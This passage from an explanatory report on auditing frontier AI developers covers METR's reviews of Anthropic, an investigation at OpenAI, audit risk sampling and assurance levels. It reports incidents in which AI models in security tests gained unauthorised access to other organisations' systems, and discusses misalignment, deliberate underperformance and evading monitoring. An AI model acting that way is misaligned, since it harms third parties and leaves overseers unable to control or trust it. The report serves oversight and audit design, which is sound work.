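The company may also change a system's configuration after the audit. The same model can carry very different risks depending on its standing instructions, filters and tools. If the auditor tests a chatbot in May and the company gives it access to customers' email in June, her results no longer apply to the product. Sometimes the real configuration differs from the documented one from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns security tests that were supposed to run without internet access but had it because of a mistake in the set-up. An auditor who read only the test plan would have missed the mistake.

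Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with innocent-looking pieces of the same task in several others, and a program that links many such steps could then assemble the result. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong, so an auditor who tested only the model would overestimate the risk.

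Finally, a company might require customers to log in, limit how many requests they can send and watch for abuse, yet store the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's protections. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers.

These examples make a good case that a narrow audit can mislead, but they do not show that company-wide audits work better. Brundage and colleagues accept that such audits are hard to carry out, and they call for research into a standard way to combine the findings. Readers could also make the reverse mistake and trust a product because its maker got a good report.

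### What an institutional reviewer examines

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Hardware is useful to check because records of computing time can reveal activity that nobody mentioned. If a developer can account for only 80% of the time its chips were running, the other 20% may reflect careless records or a large undisclosed training run.

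Knowing how a company is governed helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. She needs to know who is responsible for what, how staff produced the documents she is reading, and what incentives the writers had. For example, she has reason to repeat some of the tests in a safety report if the people who wrote it would have lost a bonus over a delayed launch.

To examine release decisions, an auditor could pick one past launch and find out who had the power to stop it, what they knew at the time and whether anyone objected. She should do the same for internal use, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on how models are reviewed before internal use and how that use is monitored. An auditor could compare these descriptions with the records for a particular model.

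METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has carried out most of the reviews described here.

Staff interviews can uncover habits that no policy would record, such as cutting corners to meet deadlines. Brundage and colleagues think such habits can show where safeguards may be weak. Auditors still have to check what staff tell them against documents and logs. The assessors in the two pilots by Kim and colleagues did not do this.

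Incident records show how a company performs when something goes wrong. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion at Hugging Face until about a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence of its own responsibility until 20 July, a day after an internal alert. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A reviewer would want to know who had seen those signals and why nobody acted on them.

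An outsider's request for records can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and the company's own model, Claude, reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An outside reviewer could strengthen that result by reading a sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared.

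### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, and it has asked METR to check several of them. The first of these checks was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count that review among the first to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels. METR thought its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

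METR has also rejected some of Anthropic's arguments. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

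The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the August report, Anthropic had based its case on eight claims, including that the models probably could not do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of that report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

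Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The conclusion that the risk is low may not hold for future models, because each new model is likely to be more capable.

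In November METR published a much deeper study of a narrower question: how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help to build better models may improve them faster than it can test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

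They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their evidence included the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores.

| Analysis of the benchmark index | Speed since October 2025 relative to before |
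|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The result depends heavily on the method. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain.

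Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

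In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compares the new evidence with Anthropic's August report. METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The companion review also depended on access to private documents. Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement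 may well have been true, but it was more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

Such details can affect what people expect from AI. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the November assessment led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. Those readers had to rely on METR's judgement for much of that assessment.

The October review and the November assessment were both narrower than an audit of the whole company. One was based on a single document, and the other addressed a single question, though with broad access.

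### The investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned one two-day visit at the end of July, but the company invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. The three of them spent at most 18 person-days on site, compared with roughly 140 for METR's assessment of research at Anthropic.

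The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, including which models took part and what instructions they had. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI also set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded related events in May and after 13 July. It also excluded four of the main things an institutional reviewer would want to know: how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how good its own investigation was, how it planned to prevent a repeat, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

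OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 full transcripts, and they interviewed nine researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and they had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The larger set came from a simpler search, and the investigators could verify that it had captured most of the relevant activity.

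The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI did much of the analysis. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and warned that its work was often unreliable.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. Its feedback also led to corrections and to changes in the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators wrote at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

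Critics said nobody should call this an independent investigation. OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions and controlled what the investigators could publish. It could also refuse to invite them next time if it disliked the result. Some praised the investigators' work but objected to the terms. One wanted a law that would give investigators, after serious incidents, the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

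The investigators anticipated part of this criticism. METR acknowledges in a footnote that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims, and thought OpenAI had set a strong precedent by opening a live investigation and sharing more data when asked.

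OpenAI could have ended the investigation after two days, and the additional data made the answers to the seven questions much more reliable. But readers cannot tell which passages the investigators softened, and the choice of questions kept attention on the AI agents rather than the company's decisions.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for a long period, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. This includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

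The main advantage of embedding evaluators is that they can follow a model's training and the decisions about its release as they happen, and talk to staff directly. They would also be more likely than a visitor to notice a changed configuration or an unannounced internal model. But after sharing an office for years, they and the staff may come to share the same assumptions. Anthropic acknowledged that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

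A month later Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The company was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

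The six-person METR team has company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If outsiders cannot repeat a test, giving evaluators employee-like access may only mean that outsiders have to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

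### Who decides what the public reads

News reports described the new arrangement differently. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasised that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, because a company can allow a conclusion while redacting the evidence for it.

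| Engagement | What the reviewers saw | The company's power over publication | How it used that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part | No veto and no redactions |
| Research assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |
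| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and nine interviews | Could redact non-public information | Redacted some details, none important except where noted |

A veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three worst, readers will see seven fairly good ones and may not know that the others exist. Similarly, some employers paid for one of New York City's hiring audits and then declined to post it. A right to redact does less damage if the reviewer can disclose that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it, as METR could.

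Redaction still leaves outsiders unable to judge the company's motives. Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could speed up other developers, is plausible, and many people worried about AI risk would agree with it. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial advantage. As a partial solution, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator could then judge whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion.

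### Payment and other forms of dependence

Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said money from a shared pool or a government would be better but that neither source exists yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has two reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates.

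This fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own standard. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients and would survive the loss of this contract, so "depend" may be too strong. But the team doing the evaluation could depend on the contract much more than Accenture as a whole does.

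METR, by contrast, is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, according to its website. AI companies give it access to their models and free credits to use them. Free credits are less of a temptation than a fee, because an evaluator cannot pay salaries with them, but they give the company some control over how much the evaluator can examine. OpenAI, for example, agreed to raise the amount of text the investigators could analyse from 40 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) per minute on their first visit to 400 million on their third.

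The investigators' footnote also suggests that an evaluator can refuse payment and still not be fully independent. OpenAI did not pay them, but the hope of future access affected some of their choices. An evaluator that specialises in frontier models has only a handful of companies to study, so losing access to one would rule out a large share of its possible work.

It is hard to tell how much payment by the audited company changes an auditor's findings, because in none of these engagements did a paid and an unpaid reviewer examine the same evidence. METR's unpaid reviews include several conclusions that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, but paid auditors have also been critical. KPMG did not give TikTok a clean result, and the civil rights auditors commissioned by Facebook sharply criticised its decisions.

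A paying company's influence is easier to see before and after the audit, when it can usually choose the auditor, negotiate the questions and decide whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor can answer every question honestly and still leave out the company's worst problem because no question covered it. OpenAI had similar control over the questions without paying anyone, so changing how auditors are paid would not be enough to solve this.

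Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient firm. People who move between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before taking up certain roles. An accreditation programme could hold auditors to account. Auditors could set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find a problem, while companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

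They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In one arrangement, every frontier developer would contribute to a fund, and an outside body would assign the auditors. A developer could no longer reward a friendly auditor with another contract, but it could still refuse to let an auditor in unless a law or binding agreement gave the auditor a right of access.

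## Methods for deciding how deep an audit should go

METR spent much longer on its research assessment at Anthropic than the investigators spent at OpenAI, but no agreed scale exists for judging whether either effort was enough. Financial auditors have one, though it relies heavily on judgement, and several proposals for AI audits borrow from it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the standard that the European platform auditors followed, defines reasonable and limited assurance. In the edition published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), an auditor who gives reasonable assurance must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level". An auditor who gives limited assurance may accept a higher risk and do less work, as long as the result increases readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount. Neither definition includes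 a percentage.

Readers can recognise the level of assurance from the wording of the opinion. ICAEW's *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, a British accountancy body's guide to auditing environmental and social figures, has the auditor state that the figures are reasonably stated when she gives reasonable assurance, but only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a serious error when she gives limited assurance. An auditor who looked at very little could truthfully write the latter, so ICAEW wants the report to describe the work she did.

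Both levels also depend on materiality, the size at which an error could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the report. Auditors of company accounts usually set this threshold using a benchmark such as profit before tax.

Suppose the vendor of the invented hiring tool claims that it reads 95% of CVs correctly. If the true figure is 94.6%, the supermarket would probably buy the tool anyway, so the error is not material to the supermarket. It could still be material to applicants if most of the misread CVs came from people with foreign qualifications. The auditor therefore has to decide whose decisions count before setting a materiality threshold. Brundage and colleagues also report that there is no consensus on how much an AI model can change before an audit no longer applies to it.

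### The audit risk formula

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of American listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides audit risk, the chance that an audit reports no serious problem when there is one, into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises in the first place, before anyone checks for it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it too. Auditors often multiply them:

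$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

The auditor can't change the first two, but she can reduce detection risk by doing more work. Suppose she worries that the hiring tool misreads some CVs and records experienced applicants as having no experience. She puts the inherent risk at 0.8 and the chance that the vendor's own tests would miss the fault at 0.5. If she wants an audit risk of 5%, she can accept a detection risk of

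$$\frac{0.05}{0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.125$$

She also decides that the fault is material if it affects at least 2% of CVs. If it affects exactly 2%, a randomly chosen CV has a 98% chance of being unaffected, so the chance that n checks all miss the fault is 0.98ⁿ. She needs 103 checks to bring this below 0.125. If she can't trust the vendor's tests at all, control risk is 1, the acceptable detection risk falls to 0.0625, and she needs 138 checks.

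| Inherent risk | Control risk | Acceptable detection risk | Checks to find a fault in 2% of CVs | Checks to find a fault in 0.2% of CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 103 | 1,039 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.0625 | 138 | 1,385 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 92 |

In this example, distrusting the vendor adds only 35 checks, while looking for a fault one-tenth as common adds more than 900. The materiality threshold can therefore affect the number of checks much more than the auditor's trust in the vendor does.

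The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, includes a similar case. If an auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company procedure and finds no failures in 60 items, she may conclude that the true rate is acceptably low, because a true rate of 5% would produce no failures only about 4.6% of the time. The standard also splits detection risk in two, so that she can check fewer items when other tests could catch the same errors. If a separate comparison of the tool's output with personnel records had a 50% chance of catching the misread CVs, she would need 69 random checks instead of 103.

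### Where the comparison with accounts fails

The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise the fault when she sees it. She can recognise a misread CV, but she cannot tell from any single CV that the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need roughly 850 applicants from each group.

She also needs a complete list of applications to sample from. Random sampling works even if the faults are clustered, for example among applicants to one store, but the PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. If the hiring software discards some files before scoring them and keeps no record, she could check every score and never learn about those applicants.

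An auditor of a chatbot has no list of future conversations to sample from. To have the same 87.5% chance of finding a fault that affects one prompt in a million, the auditor would need about two million random checks. An attacker who searches for the fault deliberately may find it much faster.

Deliberate concealment is a problem even in ordinary accounting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that auditors may concentrate on errors and overlook fraud. If a company recognises the auditor's test questions, it can make 138 clean results worthless.

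Multiplying the risks can also underestimate the combined risk if the vendor and the auditor use the same tests. Suppose each would miss half of all serious faults. A quarter of the faults will get past both if their tests are unrelated, but half will if the auditor repeats the vendor's tests.

Finally, someone has to estimate the risks that go into the formula. An auditor of CV software can at least look at how often similar products have failed. Nobody has such a record for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, so an inherent risk of 0.1 or 0.001 would be little more than a guess. Even for company accounts, the PCAOB cautions that the formula does not include every factor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that the European platform audits nevertheless use the same three kinds of risk.

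### Choosing the question and the auditor

The formula helps only after the auditor has decided what to look for. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, recommends choosing an audit's scope to fit its purpose. The report describes a spectrum from exploratory to specific.

In an exploratory audit of the hiring tool, the auditor might watch recruiters and talk to rejected applicants without a fixed list of harms. In a structured audit, she would work through a set list, such as discrimination, privacy and security. In a focused audit, she would examine a single harm by several methods, perhaps combining data and interviews to learn why fewer women get job interviews. In a specific audit, she would measure one thing against a fixed standard, such as an impact ratio of 0.8.

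Bogen combines this spectrum with three degrees of independence. Independence is low when the company's own staff do the work, medium when a credible and reasonably disinterested party does it, and high when outsiders can choose their questions and publish their findings freely. Any scope can go with any degree of independence.

Bogen, in the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), placed New York City's hiring audits at the specific end of the scale, with medium to high independence. She thinks they are excellent for comparing organisations but badly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. The law required the auditors to report a particular number, so this weakness is not necessarily a fault in their work.

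The same mismatch can occur in red-teaming. A company looking for unforeseen harms needs a varied group of testers who can use the system freely, but one testing whether a particular safeguard works may do better with a few specialists and a strict protocol. Bogen also wants auditors to define an unacceptable result before they run a test, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

However, her two scales do not measure depth, so careful and hasty calculations of the same impact ratio would have the same position on both.

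### Three layers of a language model audit

Many hiring tools could run on another company's general-purpose language model, which raises the question of whom to audit. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) proposes three connected audits.

A governance audit examines the company that develops the language model. The auditor reviews how the company manages quality and risk, makes sure it has recorded how it built the model, and identifies who is responsible for what. A model audit happens after the initial training but before anyone adapts the model for a particular product. The auditor tests at least how well the model performs, how it responds to unexpected inputs, how easily someone can extract its training data, and how truthful it is. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as the hiring tool, and continues after launch because the product's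 effects may change.

The results of each audit should inform the others. If the application auditor finds that the tool misreads foreign qualifications, the developer can test the underlying model for the same weakness, and the governance auditor can check whether the developer has a procedure for receiving such reports.

Mökander and colleagues considered adding governance audits for the companies that build applications, but thought these would be hard to carry out because there are so many companies. Without them, an audit can miss weaknesses in how an organization works. At the Barcelona employment agency, for example, nobody recorded the analysts' search terms. An application auditor could still discover this, but she would have to look beyond the software to how people used it.

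### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers combine scope, access and time in one grade.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through a programming interface. She can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, see its scores for possible next words and switch off its safety filters. She runs her own tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and does some red-teaming. The company gives her an organisation chart, a limited set of private documents and written statements about how it trained the model. She interviews key staff about who reports to whom, but accepts most of what the company tells her.

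An AAL-2 auditor examines one or more systems and the company's wider practices. She has grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, some of the training data, records of computing use and information about past incidents. She repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and confirms that the model she tested is the one in use. She also interviews staff in several departments and compares their accounts with records of release decisions. She bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she collected, but still assumes that her samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving her.

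At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to all models and can inspect any of the company's systems or decisions, interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety. Software continuously monitors for changes to the models and for undisclosed training, and the auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors.

AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat and spend heavily on it. Several separately chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, use logs that reveal tampering, take apart sample chips to look for hidden changes, and pay rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues draw on how arms control treaties are verified for this level, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

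| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in documents, basic safeguard failures | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs, serious misstatements | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
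| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring, and compromised hardware suppliers | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
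| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027, with large investments soon | Possibly late 2027, with large investments soon |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are loose guesses. The forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also very uncertain, because both levels depend on technology that was not ready when they wrote. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in length and access, but not in breadth.

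Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open which level should apply to which company. They recommend only a minimum of AAL-1 for frontier AI and a near-term goal of AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. The latter might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best available.

### Access levels for dangerous-capability tests

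A company that promises an "AAL-2 audit" could still disagree with the auditor about what to show her. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out more precisely what a company could provide. It defines three access levels (ALs), which combine access to the model, information about it and time. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

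| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; control over filters | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, how the safety filters work | At least 20 | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
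| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, responses of the filters | Settings of the deployed product, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 | A model with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | All internal values, further training by any method, direct access to filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

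Even AL1 would give evaluators more time than they have sometimes had. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

The three kinds of access affect one another. An evaluator with five days can't read thousands of pages of test reports, so more information would not help her much. Seeing the model's word probabilities can save her time, because she can estimate from one response how likely the model is to give each answer instead of asking the same question repeatedly. But one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, a full list of the training data may not help her find a secret trigger phrase that she could find in the model's internals.

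AL1 and AAL-1 have similar names but give an auditor different access. Brundage and colleagues give the AAL-1 auditor the scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access and exclude from AL1. The access levels apply only to tests for dangerous abilities. The experiments on access, data and computing power suggest that enough genuine outputs may be all an auditor needs to measure the hiring tool's parity gap.

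### Criteria for a pass and a card for the report

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published set of conditions. She first learns how the system works and what the rule requires. The company then submits documents, which she uses to form a preliminary view on each condition. Next she checks whether the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation or examining message logs. She publishes her opinion with the result for each condition, and the system receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

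The auditor can run the tests herself or review tests the company has run. Reviewing is cheaper when a company has many algorithms, but makes it easier to approve bad work.

The framework's worked example uses the reviewing approach for New York City's hiring law and has three parts. For the statistics, the company must define a positive outcome, justify the choice, describe its data and report impact ratios with tests of statistical significance. For governance, it must name someone responsible for the risk of bias and prove that this person has done the job and can influence the product. For risk assessment, it must show that it has identified and evaluated the relevant ways the tool could be biased.

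The three parts are meant to work together. For example, if the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the impact ratio measures who reaches that page or only who scores above the median.

A criterion audit can still become a checklist review if the auditor accepts documents without checking them. According to the framework, companies may also shop for the most lenient auditor, and auditors have an incentive to make their audits easy to pass while the rules are weak.

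An audit card helps readers judge how deep an audit went, but does not set that depth. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that reports cover six subjects: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also recommends that auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

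Researchers scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each subject or principle 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for thorough information. The average score was 0.86. Only seven reports described the auditors' access and resources, and only three gave details about selection, payment or conflicts of interest. No report explicitly stated what would make its results out of date. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, so a careless audit could score well if it was thoroughly reported. Confidentiality may also explain some of the gaps.

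### The hiring tool, seven ways

| Method | What it helps to decide about the hiring tool | What it leaves to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Audit risk formula | How many CVs to check | The risks to enter, and how common a fault must be to matter |
| Scope and independence | Whether to search for unknown harms or measure a known one, and who should do it | How thoroughly to look |
| Three layers | How to divide the work between the language model, its developer and the tool | How deep to go in each layer |
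| AI Assurance Levels | How much of the vendor's word to accept | Whether grades for frontier developers suit a small software firm |
| Access levels | What the developer of the underlying model should open, and for how long | How recruiters use the scores |
| Criterion audit | What the tool must satisfy to pass | Whether those are the right conditions |
| Audit card | What to disclose in the report | The audit itself |

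An auditor could use several of these methods in sequence. She might start with a week of exploratory work in the supermarket's recruitment office and find that recruiters read only the top twenty names for each vacancy. She would then narrow the question to whether women reach the top twenty as often as men, and calculate how many applicants her sample needs to detect a gap large enough to matter.

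She can run this test without the model's weights, but she should take the scores from the supermarket's own records instead of asking the vendor to produce new ones. If she found a gap and the supermarket wanted to know the cause, she would need deeper access to the tool. She would state in her report that she had not examined the vendor's other clients, and that the results would no longer apply once the vendor retrained the model.

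### Cost, false precision and missing evidence

Money and time are good reasons not to give every system a deep audit. At fifteen minutes each, 103 CV checks would take about 26 hours, which even a small vendor could manage. But that vendor might go out of business if it had to pay for anything like an AAL-2 audit. Companies also have to provide staff and secure facilities, and a long audit can delay a release. Staufer and colleagues add that writing a thorough audit card takes time that small auditing teams may not have.

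Deciding how deep an audit should go requires comparing its price with the harm a missed fault could do. The PCAOB justifies sampling similarly, by comparing the cost of checking everything with the consequences of a wrong conclusion. A million dollars is a lot to spend on auditing a tool that one supermarket uses, but not on auditing a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

The objection that the formula gives false precision is harder to answer. With an inherent risk of 0.3 and a control risk of 0.2, the formula requires 10 checks instead of 103, and an auditor could defend either these estimates or the ones that led to 103. If the two risks multiply to 0.05 or less, she has met her 5% target without checking any CVs. A company that pays for the audit has an interest in low estimates. One remedy is to set control risk at 1 unless the auditor has tested the company's controls herself,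 and to publish the result for several plausible values of inherent risk.

Numbered levels have a milder form of the same problem. An AAL-2 auditor examines "key systems", but two auditors could disagree about which systems are key. Both reports would be labeled AAL-2 even if one auditor had missed the riskiest system.

The most serious objection is that nobody has validated the levels against outcomes. Charnock and colleagues based theirs on published research, expert discussions and current practice, while Brundage and colleagues drew on other industries. These are sensible starting points. An auditor with more access and time will plausibly find more, although the *AuditBench* experiments showed that deeper access does not guarantee a better audit. No study has shown how many more serious faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit, or whether the difference is worth the extra cost.

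Researchers could compare two levels of audit by having separate teams audit the same company, one at each level, and checking each team's findings against the faults that emerge over the next year or two. Major incidents are too rare to give a quick answer, so the comparison would also have to count near misses and faults that the company later finds itself. The company would need to agree beforehand to report these, including any that both teams missed.

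## Laws and standards that set the depth of an audit

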